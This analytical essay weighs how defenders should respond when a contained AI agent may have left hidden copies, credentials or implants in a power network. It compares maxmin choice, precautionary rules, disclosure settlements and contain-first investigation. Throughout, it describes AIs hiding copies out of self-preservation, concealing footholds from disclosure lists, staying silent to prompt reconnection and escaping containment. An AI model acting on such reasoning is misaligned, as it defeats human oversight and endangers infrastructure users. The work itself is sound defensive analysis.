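Maxmin choice replaces the missing probability with a set of possible ones. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986; final version 1989) starts from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and another holds 100 black and red balls in an unknown mixture. A player chooses an urn and a colour, and wins $100 if a ball drawn from that urn is that colour.

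People tend not to care which colour they bet on, but they prefer the urn with the known mixture. No single probability can explain this. Someone who prefers the known urn when betting on black must think black has less than an even chance in the other urn. They must think the same about red, but the two chances have to add up to 1.

Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that people consider several probabilities possible and judge each bet by the lowest expected value that any of them gives. They prove that anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of conditions will choose as if following this rule. One condition is uncertainty aversion: someone who finds two bets equally good will think a mixture of them at least as good as either. The proof shows that the rule is consistent, but a government can't use it to decide which probabilities to consider, because it derives the set from preferences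 a person already has.

Suppose the power company's managers think *q* could be anywhere from 0.1% to 20%. At 20%, they can expect to lose 200 by keeping the network running and 50 by shutting it down completely, so they shut it down. Whatever the range, they compare its highest value with *C* / (*eL*) and ignore the rest. If they cannot exclude any probability, the highest value is 100%, and they act as if a foothold certainly exists.

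A search that finds nothing can still change the decision if investigators can guarantee a minimum sensitivity, because the result then lowers the highest value too. If the sensitivity might be zero, the highest value does not change.

### The precautionary principle

Governments and campaigners have written many versions of the precautionary principle. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible damage. This weak version only stops people from using doubt as an excuse for delay. Sunstein's 2003 article also quotes a strong version from a European conference on the seas, which treats doubt itself as a reason to act. Under this version, "even a small amount of doubt" about an activity's safety is sufficient to stop it if the worst case is serious enough.

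*‘We simply do not know’* sets out a more limited version that the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed in 2006. He imagines a choice between one option where you either receive $100 or get shot, and another where you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If nobody can say how likely each result is, it seems sensible to take the second option and give up the chance of an extra $50. This choice follows the maximin rule, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

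Gardiner borrows three conditions from John Rawls for when this rule makes sense: people have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gaining more than the cautious option guarantees, and the alternative could lead to something they cannot accept. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. Hopster, who defends a precautionary principle for climate decisions, finds that scholars on all sides appear to agree on this requirement.

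The argument applies to footholds when a capable AI has had access to the network, which makes a foothold a realistic possibility. Investigators cannot put a reliable probability on it, and the worst result of leaving it there would be unacceptable. The argument concludes that if people can manage without the system, they should compare only the worst outcomes and shut it down. Under this version, being unable to rule out a foothold is not enough to justify a shutdown, because many far-fetched dangers cannot be ruled out either.

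### The one percent doctrine

Ron Suskind's 2006 book *The One Percent Doctrine* describes a much blunter rule. Two months after the 11 September 2001 attacks, advisers briefed US Vice President Dick Cheney about Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, a former Pakistani atomic energy official. According to the London Review of Books, Mahmood had met Osama bin Laden in Kandahar a month before the attacks. The advisers did not know whether he had offered to help al-Qaeda obtain a nuclear weapon. In a passage Suskind read aloud for PBS, Cheney concluded that if there was a 1% chance of such help, "we have to treat it as a certainty, in terms of our response".

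The American Prospect's *Doctrinal Errors* reports Suskind's view that the doctrine separates analysis from action and makes mere suspicion the standard. *The Illusion Of Security* (Patrick, 2008) excerpts a review in which the philosopher Jeremy Waldron explains why officials might find this liberating. They used to work to find out whether a threat was real before they responded, but under the doctrine, the smallest significant chance leaves them no choice but to act.

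Treating 1% as a certainty multiplies the expected loss by 100. At a probability of 1%, the doctrine gives the same answer as the shutdown threshold only if the loss is at least 100 times the cost of a complete shutdown. For a shutdown that removes 30% of the risk, the loss would have to be about 333 times the cost. In the example, it is only 20 times the cost. Under the doctrine, all 910 companies with a residual probability of 1.1% would shut down, spending 45,500 to prevent losses of 10,000.

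Read literally, the doctrine still requires an estimate of the probability, and a good search that found nothing could bring that estimate below 1%. If the estimate started at 10%, the search would need about a 91% chance of detecting a foothold that was there. Waldron's phrase "smallest significant chance" gives investigators no number to aim for.

### Risks created by the precaution

Sunstein mainly objects that the strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including the precaution itself. A ban on nuclear power can lead a country to burn more coal. Strict limits on arsenic in drinking water can lead people to use private wells that contain more arsenic. After the Chernobyl accident, Soviet authorities moved 400,000 people away from the fallout. Sunstein cites a critic who thinks they should have weighed the anxiety, depression and suicides associated with the move against the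 harm it may have prevented.

A widespread shutdown of power or communications, Gruetzemacher's Class 2, could also be catastrophic in the worst case, especially if operators fail to restart the grid before supplies run out. A rule that forbids any activity whose safety is even slightly in doubt would therefore forbid both this shutdown and leaving a possible foothold in place.

If a shutdown that costs 50 also has a 2% chance of causing a further loss of 5,000, its expected cost is 150. This raises the threshold from 5% to 15% if the shutdown removes all the risk from footholds, and from about 17% to 50% if it removes 30% of it.

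The maxmin rule no longer gives a single answer either. Suppose managers know only that the chance of this further loss is between zero and 2%, and that *q* is between 0.1% and 20%. If they keep the network running, their expected loss is at most 200. With a complete shutdown, it is at most 150, so they would shut the network down. With a shutdown that removes only 30% of the risk, it could reach 290, so they would keep the network running. Managers who used the worst case for the foothold but the usual cost for the shutdown would miss this difference.

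### The choice of worst case, and when to stop

Critics also argue that people choose their worst cases arbitrarily. Bertram (2008), in *The one per cent doctrine*, points out that the US government applied the doctrine to military and terrorist threats but did not treat climate change as a certainty. The government was selective even within security policy. Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) notes that the Bush administration had obviously not reacted to every one percent threat as if it were certain.

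Sunstein's explanation is that people pay most attention to dangers that come easily to mind, and focus on how bad an outcome would be while neglecting how likely it is. Evans (2012) makes a similar complaint in *Nightmare Scenario* about what the security expert Bruce Schneier calls "worst-case thinking", which Schneier says substitutes imagination for thinking.

People can imagine many worst cases involving hidden footholds. One person may fear that a copy will rebuild itself while defenders wait, which is a reason to shut down, while another may fear that an implant will act once a shutdown begins, which is a reason not to. A search that finds nothing might not rule out either possibility.

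A rule triggered by a possibility that nobody can disprove may also prevent operators from ever restarting. Sunstein observes that strong precaution can impose a burden of proof that people cannot meet. A power company, for example, could have to prove its network clean before reconnecting it, and the shutdown might not provide that proof.

Suppose managers start with a probability *q* of 10% and must keep acting until it falls below 1%. If each shutdown removes 30% of the remaining risk, they will need seven shutdowns. But if every shutdown reaches the same machines, the first lowers *q* to 7% and the rest don't lower it any further.

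Worst-case rules also require drastic action more often as AI agents gain access to more systems. Sunstein imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability and pays to eliminate each one. It could run out of money before dealing with serious dangers that are almost certain.

### Replies from defenders of precaution

Sunstein's objection applies most strongly to the strong and universal form of the principle. He considers the weak versions sensible and suggests matching the response to the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, while stronger evidence might justify disclosure or regulation. Gardiner's version also avoids part of the objection, because it considers only realistic threats. But its defenders must judge the risks of a shutdown by the same standard as the risks of a hidden AI. If they count an AI copy that nobody has seen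 as a realistic threat, they cannot dismiss a failed restart of the grid just because it has not happened yet.

Defenders can also argue that the two worst cases do not cancel out, because humanity might recover from only one of them. A long blackout could kill a great many people, but survivors could rebuild the grid and learn from the mistake. If an AI took permanent control, nobody would be able to correct anything. On this view, people should accept a terrible but recoverable loss to avoid a permanent one.

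*‘We simply do not know’* gives this reply some support. Sunstein suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes, and what people lose by avoiding it. He compares an option with results from −5 to 10 with one with results from −6 to 15. The second is attractive if the difference between −5 and −6 is trivial, but the first is much more attractive if that difference is a matter of life and death, even if the probabilities are unknown.

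But this reply depends on the shutdown removing the permanent danger. If a copy might survive, the worst outcome of shutting down is that people suffer the harm of the shutdown and lose everything anyway. In the example, that is a loss of 1,050, while the worst loss from leaving the systems running is 1,000. A strict maximin rule would therefore favour leaving them running.

Supporters of an incomplete shutdown have to use probabilities again to defend it, by showing that it removes some minimum share of the risk. With *q* at up to 20%, *C* at 50 and *L* at 1,000, that share is 25%. How much a real shutdown would remove depends on where copies could be, which can't be determined by any decision rule.

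Defenders could decide in advance what would allow a restart. They might require searches with a proven minimum sensitivity, or a probability below a stated figure that a foothold remains. Investigators could meet such a standard, unlike an open-ended demand for proof, but defenders would have to accept some risk.

### Which conditions hidden footholds meet

Surviving credentials easily pass the test of realism, since companies lose track of working accounts even when no intruder is involved. A surviving copy would need much more to rebuild itself and threaten human control: suitable processors, time and a way to turn computing power into influence. A government cannot use evidence of surviving credentials to justify a shutdown aimed at such a copy.

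The condition that reliable probabilities be absent is only partly met. Tests with planted examples give investigators a rough idea of how sensitive their searches are, so most cases will involve a range of probabilities. Sunstein thinks that regulators rarely face complete uncertainty, though he accepts that they sometimes do. If investigators could show that *q* was between 0.02% and 0.05%, a strict maximin rule would still require managers to accept any loss to avoid the worst case, which few people would find reasonable. Maxmin choice avoids this result because it uses the top of the range, 0.05%, instead of treating the worst case as certain.

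Whether a shutdown meets Gardiner's condition about what people give up depends on what defenders would shut down. A developer that suspends one model may give up little, and so may a company that isolates a network it can run by hand for a few weeks. People who lose power across a region give up a great deal, so the most drastic measures fail the condition. For the least disruptive measures, the condition adds little because the ordinary threshold is already very low.

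Worst-case rules therefore matter most when the possible loss is permanent, the range of probabilities is wide, and the protective measure imposes only a moderate burden. Sunstein concludes that people can reasonably take strong protective measures against catastrophes of unknown probability when it would be imprudent to wait and learn. Whether waiting is imprudent depends largely on whether defenders can contain the AI while they investigate. The power company has already disconnected its control network, so its managers can learn more before they decide whether to destroy anything.

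## The case for settlement: disclosure, guarantees and the incentive to hide

The power company's investigators searched for three weeks, although the agent they had stopped may have been able to tell them from the start whether it had left anything behind. Advocates of a settlement want agents to disclose what they have left, because disclosure may be the only way to learn of a foothold that no search would find.

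Defenders could treat the AI's answer as a second search. Suppose an AI with a foothold would admit it with probability *h*. If the AI denies having one, the probability of a foothold falls by the same formula as after a clean search, with *h* in place of *s*. The 7.2% that remained after the weaker search falls to about 3.7% if *h* is 50%, and about 1.5% if *h* is 80%. An AI that expects defenders to destroy it whatever it says has no reason to admit anything, so a policy of certain destruction keeps *h* close to zero.

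### How a policy of destruction can create footholds

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagines a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and finds an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, and the householder may shoot because he suspects the burglar thinks this. Each man's fear gives the other more reason to be afraid, a problem Schelling calls the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

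Footholds can start a similar spiral. An AI with no plans to attack anyone might still hide a copy in case defenders shut it down without warning. Defenders cannot tell this precaution from preparation for an attack. If they learn that AIs hide copies, they will be more willing to shut systems down on suspicion, which will give other AIs more reason to hide copies. Salib and Goldstein (2026) describe the AI's side of this spiral in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They argue that an AI that reasons strategically would foresee that people want to switch it off, and might spread copies of itself across the internet beforehand.

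Suppose that 2% of AIs in the position of the company's agent would create a foothold whatever defenders did. Another 20% would create one only if they expected defenders to destroy everything even after a search found nothing. As in the earlier example, the search has a sensitivity of 30%, and a complete shutdown is justified if the probability of a foothold is above 5%.

Defenders with a reputation for restraint start with a 2% probability that a hidden foothold exists. A clean search lowers that to 1.4%, so they have no reason to destroy anything. Defenders with a reputation for destruction start at 22% and are still at 16.5% after a clean search, so they have good reason to keep destroying systems. Each group's policy looks correct to the people following it, but the second group has caused most of the footholds it is worried about.

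Nobody has measured how many AIs would respond to a reputation in this way. If very few would, restraint gains defenders almost nothing.

### Salib and Goldstein's attack game

Salib, a legal scholar, and Goldstein argue that existing law gives an AI good reason to fear shutdown. An AI is its developer's property, so the developer may retrain or delete it at will, and courts and police would back the developer if the AI resisted. Developers also have a commercial motive to replace an AI whose goals differ from theirs, because a system whose goals overlap 40% with its owner's is worth much less than one whose goals overlap 80%. The developer benefits from the shutdown, but an AI that fights back may harm anyone it expects to side with the developer.

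The model is a game in which humans and AIs can each attack or ignore the other. For humans, attacking includes shutting AIs down and retraining them. Attackers try to disable their opponent permanently, because an opponent that survived could regroup. The table shows illustrative payoffs.

| | AI attacks | AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans ignore the AI | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

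Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does. Against a peaceful opponent it gets 5,000 instead of 3,000, and against one that attacks it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Both sides therefore attack and end up with 1,000 each, when they would have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and only the order of the payoffs matters. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that a different order would produce a different game. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

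Threatening the AI with further punishment makes no difference, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. A legal right against deletion can help, but only if there is enough to share for both sides to prefer the arrangement to their alternatives. Suppose humans may no longer destroy an AI but may still make it work for them, and that an obedient AI gets 1,500 while humans get 3,500. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and humans prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. If there is only 3,999 to share, no such arrangement is possible, because the AI needs more than 1,000 and humans need more than 3,000. Humans would also struggle to convince an AI that they would keep respecting the right as AIs became more capable.

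Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can. People might, for example, trade computing power to an AI for a cancer cure. Both sides gain a little from each trade, and a side that destroys its trading partner loses the gains from all later trades. If peace with trade is worth more than 5,000 to each side, neither does better by attacking a peaceful opponent.

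A side that expects an attack would still do better to attack, so Schelling's problem remains in a milder form. If peace is worth 6,000 to each side, a side should keep the peace when it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so, and if peace is worth 14,000, that threshold falls to 10%.

Goldstein's earlier paper proposes several other measures. Better tests of the abilities that matter in a conflict, along with war games, would help both sides agree on their odds of winning. Limits on how quickly AI abilities grow, including a ban on AIs improving other AIs, would give humans less reason to act early. He also suggests bringing AIs into democratic politics, as citizens of existing countries or of their own democratic state, because democracies have almost never fought one another, though that record comes entirely from human states. All these measures would take years, and limits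 on developers would not bind a hidden copy. They might reduce the number of AIs that want footholds, but they would not help the power company decide whether to reconnect its network.

### Exchanging a list of footholds for a guarantee

A settlement designed for that decision would be much narrower. The AI would list every copy, credential and implant it knows of, and defenders would check and remove each one. In return, its developer would promise to store the AI's weights instead of deleting them, or give some other guarantee. The guarantee would lapse if investigators later found a foothold that the AI had knowingly left off the list.

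Guaranteeing that an AI's weights will be stored on a guarded disk is cheap and fairly safe, but it may be worth little to the AI. Salib and Goldstein point out that a company forbidden to delete a model could still give nearly all its computers to a successor. An AI with goals in the world may not care much about surviving in storage. It might insist on computing time, which would cost people more and give the AI the means to act.

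A power company that rents its agent cannot promise to preserve the weights, because it does not hold them. The developer can make that promise, but under present law the AI could not sue if the developer broke it, and a government might order the weights deleted anyway. The AI may also suspect that the offer is a test, since developers often put AIs in invented situations to see how they behave.

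A developer could make its promise more believable by depositing the weights with an organisation it does not control. It could also give a human trustee the legal power to enforce the agreement, and obtain the government's consent in advance. A public record of earlier promises to AIs, and of whether the developer kept them, would help later AIs judge the offer, but the developer would have to build that record before an emergency.

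### Why defenders should believe the list

An AI could disclose nine footholds and hide a tenth, the most dangerous one. Defenders would find the nine and might relax, even though the tenth was still in place.

Let *G* be what the guarantee is worth to the AI, and *v* the value of a foothold it keeps secret. An honest AI gets *G*. An AI that hides one foothold gets *G* + *v* if investigators miss it. Assume that it gets nothing if they find it. Honesty then pays when:

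*s* > *v* / (*G* + *v*)

If the guarantee is worth 100 and the secret foothold 25, a search with a sensitivity above 20% is enough to keep the AI honest. If the foothold is worth 400, the sensitivity has to exceed 80%. As in the earlier deterrence example, a more generous guarantee means the search can be less sensitive.

But if the AI withholds a foothold, it will choose one that investigators are unlikely to find. If they have a 10% chance of finding it, a guarantee worth 100 gives the AI enough reason to disclose it only if the foothold is worth less than about 11. The agreement therefore works best for minor footholds, such as a spare password, and worst for a well-hidden copy that could rebuild itself.

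Defenders can improve these odds. They can learn something from each item on the list about how the AI hides things, and look for other footholds like it. They can also check whether the list includes footholds they have already found but not mentioned, and match penalties to omissions. Goldstein revives a 1955 idea of the physicist Leo Szilard, who suggested that rivals publish "price lists" stating in advance the penalty for each hostile act. Under a similar list for footholds, the AI might lose very little for overlooking an expired password but would lose the whole guarantee for concealing a copy. Without such distinctions, an AI that was unsure of its own records might refuse to sign, for fear of losing the guarantee over an honest mistake.

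### A list of footholds is also a list of targets

States seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though an arms race leaves both sides poorer. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that fear of cheating cannot fully explain this, because a state can prove its compliance by letting inspectors in. But inspectors also see things that would be useful in an attack. Inspection must be thorough enough to deter cheating, but not so revealing that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. If inspectors need more access than the other state can safely give, no deal is possible.

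Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct United Nations inspectors. Saddam Hussein feared that inspections would help the United States overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the office that concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. Senior American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he had weapons to hide. An AI with no footholds might similarly refuse to let people examine it, because they could learn how to retrain or defeat it. Defenders should not treat a refusal as proof that a foothold exists.

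In the first bargaining example, humans get 0.60 from a deal with an AI that has footholds and 0.40 from a strike. Once the AI has disclosed its footholds and humans have removed them, a strike would be worth 0.72, so humans would gain 0.12 by breaking their promise. An AI that foresaw this would not disclose its footholds unless humans faced a penalty of at least 0.12 for breaking the promise.

Arms negotiators have sometimes found ways to verify compliance without exposing other secrets. In talks on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s, the United States first proposed inspections anytime, anywhere, then decided it could not accept them itself. It later devised a sensor for a missile factory that would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. With this and other limits on access, the two sides reached an agreement. *Better Monitoring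 and Better Spying* (2021) lists "demonstrable control over information" among the factors that determine whether a new technology helps or hinders arms control.

Such a device would help less with footholds. After an inspection, the Soviet Union still had its permitted missiles and their secrets, but an AI that discloses a foothold soon loses it. Hiding the location from the government protects the AI only until someone removes the foothold, and after that the AI depends on the guarantee.

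Suspicion alone does not rule out an agreement. In a later book, Vaynman argues that states that expected deception have sometimes taken a calculated risk on a treaty with intensive verification when political change within a country made the future uncertain.

### Conditional disclosure

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) examines whether binding rules could make it safe to reveal a secret. In its main example, a country could avoid a war by proving that its army is strong, but inspectors would also discover the army's weak point. The rival knows only that the weak point is in one of two places. If it would gain 10 by attacking the right place and lose 15 by attacking the wrong one, it would lose 2.5 on average by guessing, so it attacks neither. After an inspection, it could attack and be sure to gain 10. The strong country therefore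 keeps inspectors out, and may have to fight a war that an inspection would have prevented. An AI that wants to prove it has footholds without revealing where they are is in a similar position.

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, each party adopts a rule under which it examines the other party's rule before acting. If the other party's rule would also have it disclose and cooperate, the first party discloses its own information and keeps to the agreement. Otherwise it discloses nothing and punishes the other party. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that parties with such rules can reach any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least as much as it could secure while the others were punishing it. These outcomes include settlements that waste nothing on fighting.

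If the rules are computer programs, two programs that keep checking each other might never stop. DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid this by giving each program a small probability ε of cooperating without checking the other. A cheat can exploit this, but it gains at most 1/(1 − ε)² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, or about 2% of that payoff when ε is 1%.

The proof assumes that parties cannot disclose anything false, that they can examine one another's rules, and that they actually follow those rules. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that no present AI or human institution is transparent enough. With footholds, the AI would also have to prove that it had nothing else to disclose. If it had lost track of a copy, even an honest disclosure would leave that copy out. A government also has no source code for an AI to read, so the AI would have to rely on laws and officials to uphold the human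 side of the bargain.

### Letting a counterpart inspect copies

DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote their paper at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a London research group that has also considered how AIs could earn one another's trust. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, suggests that AIs could copy themselves and let a counterpart inspect the copies until it understood what commitments they had made. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities.)

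The 2023 paper describes how this could work without exposing every secret. Copies of both parties would enter a secure box, where they could read each other's full code but could not affect anything outside it. They would report only what both parties' rules allowed. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete everything inside.

Clifton gives several reasons why this might fail. AIs may be able to start a destructive conflict before they can understand one another's inner workings. Designing a more transparent successor could take more time than an AI in a race has. Even a capable inspector may be unable to confirm that the other side has disclosed its real information. Clifton adds that a partial improvement could make matters worse, because a party that can commit to promises can also commit to threats.

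These proposals mainly concern AIs that deal with other AIs. When humans have contained an agent, its developer already has its weights and can inspect them without its consent. But the developer has no reliable way to read an AI's intentions from its weights. Even a perfect reading might not reveal a particular foothold, because an agent's weights normally stay the same while it works. Any record of hiding a copy would be in the agent's notes or logs, which it may have deleted. Inspecting the weights could still help investigators judge whether this kind of AI would hide copies and where it would probably put them.

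### Staged disclosure and custody

Humans and the AI could also exchange the list in stages, so that neither has to trust the other with everything at once. Suppose the AI has ten footholds, and each lowers the chance of a successful shutdown by four percentage points, so that all ten lower it from 0.9 to 0.5. If the AI discloses six, the chance rises to 0.74 and a strike is worth 0.592 to humans, slightly less than the 0.60 they get by keeping the agreement. After a seventh disclosure, a strike would be worth 0.624, so humans would be tempted to break the agreement.

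Before the seventh disclosure, humans could therefore give the AI 0.20 of the prize in a form that neither side could take or destroy in a later fight. This would leave less to fight over, so a strike would be worth only 0.576 even after the AI had disclosed all ten footholds. The AI would also have reason to finish disclosing, since it would receive 0.40 in total, compared with about 0.37 if it stopped at six and fought.

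The schedule removes the AI's incentive to strike, but humans could still demand better terms halfway through. After six disclosures, the AI could expect only about 0.21 from fighting, so humans could cut their offer almost to that level. An AI that foresaw this would want a third party to hold the full 0.40 from the start and release it as the AI made its disclosures. Coe and Vaynman also mention third parties as one way to ease the conflict between transparency and security.

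A foundation or a foreign court could hold money or stored weights, but it would be much harder to find a custodian that both sides trusted and that could resist a determined government. Humans also would not know how many footholds existed. An AI with ten could disclose six and claim to have finished, so humans would still need a search and penalties even if disclosure happened in stages.

### Whether payment would encourage intrusion

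If an AI without footholds can expect 0.08 and one with footholds can expect 0.40, an AI has an incentive to create them. Later AIs might therefore learn from a settlement to break in first and negotiate afterwards. In the earlier example of reputations, a settlement that won over the 20% of AIs that hide copies out of fear would do more harm than good if it tempted more than 20% to hide copies for gain.

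Defenders could reply by offering the same guarantee to every AI that cooperates, including those with nothing to disclose. An AI would then gain nothing by creating a foothold just to trade it for a guarantee. This is feasible if the guarantee is to store the AI's weights, but in the first bargaining example, giving every AI a large share of the prize can leave humans worse off than a strike would. The legal rights that Salib and Goldstein propose also avoid rewarding intrusion, because an AI would not have to break into anything to receive them.

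### Promises that a stronger party could break

Salib and Goldstein accept that no court could enforce a contract in which humans and AIs promised not to destroy each other, because the victims of a breach would not survive to sue. They rely instead on many small exchanges that a court could enforce. Disclosing a list of footholds would be a much larger exchange. Disclosing it in stages would divide it into smaller steps, but the last step would still leave the AI without the protection its hidden footholds gave it.

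Humans face the same danger if the AI later becomes much stronger. Salib and Goldstein think comparative advantage could keep trade worthwhile for longer than many expect. Even an AI that did every job better than people could gain by leaving some jobs to them and spending its time where its lead was greatest. But their argument, like Goldstein's earlier paper, does not cover an AI that could simply take what it wanted.

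A War on the Rocks article about verifying AI agreements between states identifies a similar limit. Some arms treaties depend partly on each side accepting that the other can hurt it, but a race whose winner might gain a lasting monopoly may offer no comparable reason for restraint. A settlement over footholds is therefore most plausible while each side can still harm the other, and it needs a way to keep that balance from shifting too far.

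### Copies that never agreed to the deal

A contained agent might sign an agreement that a copy elsewhere ignores. Salib and Goldstein suggest that copies which share the same goals and can coordinate are best understood as a single decision-maker. But a hidden copy may be unable to coordinate with the contained agent because defenders have cut the connection between them, and it may not know about the agreement. The contained agent also has little to lose by signing, while a copy at large would have to give up its freedom. A dormant implant will act when its trigger occurs, even if the agent has signed an agreement.

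Goldstein recommends building AIs on varied designs to make it harder for them to act together against humans. This would also make it harder for any one AI to sign a settlement on behalf of the others.

Defenders could respond by publishing their terms and letting each copy come forward separately. A copy with the same weights might accept an offer that the contained agent accepted, if its circumstances were similar. But the contained agent's agreement would not bind a copy that stayed silent. If the agent gives defenders a credible list of footholds, they can remove those and lower their estimate of any remaining footholds the agent would have known about. They learn much less about what a copy may have done since it left.

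## The case for containing first and destroying only after investigation

Defenders who shut everything down at once, or settle at once, act on their current estimate of *q*. A power company that has already disconnected its control network can wait and try to improve that estimate. People who favour containing first want defenders to do this before destroying anything.

Security teams already handle ordinary computer intrusions in this order. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's guide to incident response puts containment before eradication and recovery, and Gruetzemacher's May 2026 framework for AI loss-of-control incidents keeps that sequence.

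### Circuit breakers and escalation

Gruetzemacher deals with incidents in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people could regain control only by accepting extreme losses, or not at all. No response plan can help when people cannot regain control, so he would try to make such cases rarer, for instance by building robots that stop working unless people regularly renew their authorisation. He divides the remaining incidents into accidents and those that involve an adversary.

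In an accident, no AI is trying to escape. Many agents may react to one another faster than people can follow, using up electricity or money. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for these cases, which are automatic cut-offs that trip at a set limit and are easy to reset. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading when prices plunge, and the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor works on the same principle. Once the breaker has separated the systems, the trouble should stop, because no AI is trying to restart it. If the breaker fails, the systems should disconnect.

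An adversary adapts to whatever defenders do, so here Gruetzemacher recommends escalation, an idea he takes from nuclear strategy. Defenders begin with narrow measures and move to more severe ones as the danger grows, and each step requires authorisation from more senior people. They keep every measure in place until they have verified that lifting it is safe. The table shows typical measures in his three classes of severity.

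| Class | Adversary (escalation) | Accident (circuit breakers) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, defensive AI | Automatic kill switches, isolated test environments, steps that need human approval |
| 1 | Splitting or closing networks, denying computing power, a joint international response | Emergency orders from regulators, splitting national networks, limits on computing |
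| 2 | Shutting down power and production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, separating infrastructure across borders |

He thinks circuit breakers generally suit Class 2 badly, because a false alarm could itself cause a catastrophe.

The power company's disconnection is a Class 0 measure. Whether its managers should treat it as a routine interruption or as the start of an escalation depends on why the agent opened those connections. A quick reset is sensible after a software fault but dangerous if the agent was trying to escape. Gruetzemacher admits that defenders need to recognise the difference early and that his framework does not cover how to do so.

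He also proposes that defenders adopt a class of measures once an incident has done about as much damage as those measures would cause. This rule works for a visible attack, but a suspected foothold has done no damage yet. Managers would have to use the expected damage, *qL*, which gives the same shutdown threshold as before.

### Why lifting containment too early undoes it

Gruetzemacher argues that because a contained AI may survive, defenders who lift the measures too early return to the conditions they faced at the start. Copies might restart just because their machines are back in service. If the AI restarted from one of the dormant clones he describes, it would also know more about the defenders the second time.

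A quiet period is therefore poor evidence that the AI has gone. An AI that would gain from reconnection has a strong reason to stay silent, and Gruetzemacher expects people to be strongly tempted to restore infrastructure that seems inactive. In the residual-probability formula, waiting counts as a search with a sensitivity close to zero.

Replacing the network and computing equipment removes footholds whether or not anyone has found them, so it can give a near-certainty that a search rarely can. Copies on equipment that defenders leave in place would remain. Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would replace infrastructure on a very large scale, but a single power company might be able to replace one control network, especially if much of the equipment was already old.

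Defenders can also lift containment in stages. Gruetzemacher suggests that defenders might restore power while keeping networks disconnected, and that recovered systems should first run in a "safe mode" for diagnosis. The power company could reconnect one substation, let it send readings but accept no commands, and watch it for several weeks before reconnecting the next.

The framework has a large gap for hidden footholds. Gruetzemacher wants defenders to keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone, but his framework does not cover detection or verification. Managers who cannot be certain that the threat is gone need to decide how probable that must be before they reconnect, and work out whether an investigation could give them that much confidence.

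### When an investigation is worth its cost

Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 power companies have a foothold, so *q* is 10%. A foothold left in place causes a loss of 1,000. A shutdown costs 50 and removes all the risk. Containing a network during an investigation costs 5 and keeps the AI from doing harm in the meantime.

The thousand companies spend 5,000 on containment. If investigations detect 90% of footholds, ninety companies find one and shut down, at a cost of 4,500. The other 910 get a clean report and reconnect, because their remaining 1.1% probability of a foothold is below the 5% threshold. Ten of them have footholds that investigators missed, which cost 10,000. The total is 19,500, or 19.5 per company.

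With a sensitivity of 30%, 30 companies find a foothold and 970 get a clean report. Those 970 still have a 7.2% probability of a foothold, so they should shut down too. Every company then pays for both containment and a shutdown, which comes to 55. The companies would all have shut down without the investigation, so they would have saved money by skipping it.

If *K* is the cost of containment, the expected cost of investigating, and of reconnecting after a clean result, is:

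*K* + *qsC* + *q*(1 − *s*)*L*

With these figures, the result is below 50 only if the sensitivity exceeds about 58%. Between about 53% and 58%, a clean report would justify reconnecting, but the investigation would not save enough to offset the containment.

How sensitive the search must be depends on how likely a foothold was beforehand. If one was very unlikely, managers should reconnect without investigating, and if one was very likely, they should shut down without waiting. The next table shows the range in between, where investigating has the lowest expected loss.

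| Search sensitivity | Investigate if *q* is between |
|---|---|
| 30% | 1.8% and 6.3% |
| 60% | 0.9% and 10.5% |
| 90% | 0.6% and 31% |
| 99% | 0.5% and 76% |

Investigators who find a foothold may be able to remove it without shutting everything down. If removal cost 10 instead of 50, the average cost at 90% sensitivity would fall from 19.5 to 15.9. But a company that has found one foothold has more reason to suspect others, so removing that one may not be enough.

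Containing first can be worse than shutting down immediately if managers overestimate their search. Suppose they believe it has a 90% chance of finding the AI, but the AI has hidden where the chance is only 10%. They would reconnect after a clean report, and their expected loss would be 95.5, nearly twice the loss from an immediate shutdown.

### Leaks, long isolation and the pressure to reconnect

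These figures assume that the AI does no harm during containment, but an AI with a foothold might break out before investigators finish. With a search that has 90% sensitivity, shutting down at once becomes the better choice if the chance of a breakout is above about 36%. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organisation RAND, that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger. Gruetzemacher adds that restricting data centres and networks works only if the AI depends on infrastructure that authorities can reach. It may have spread to consumer devices that they cannot easily target.

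A leak is a reason to prefer a shutdown only if the shutdown would have stopped it. Destroying the control network would remove a hidden connection out of that network, but it would not affect a copy of the AI that had left before the engineers disconnected anything.

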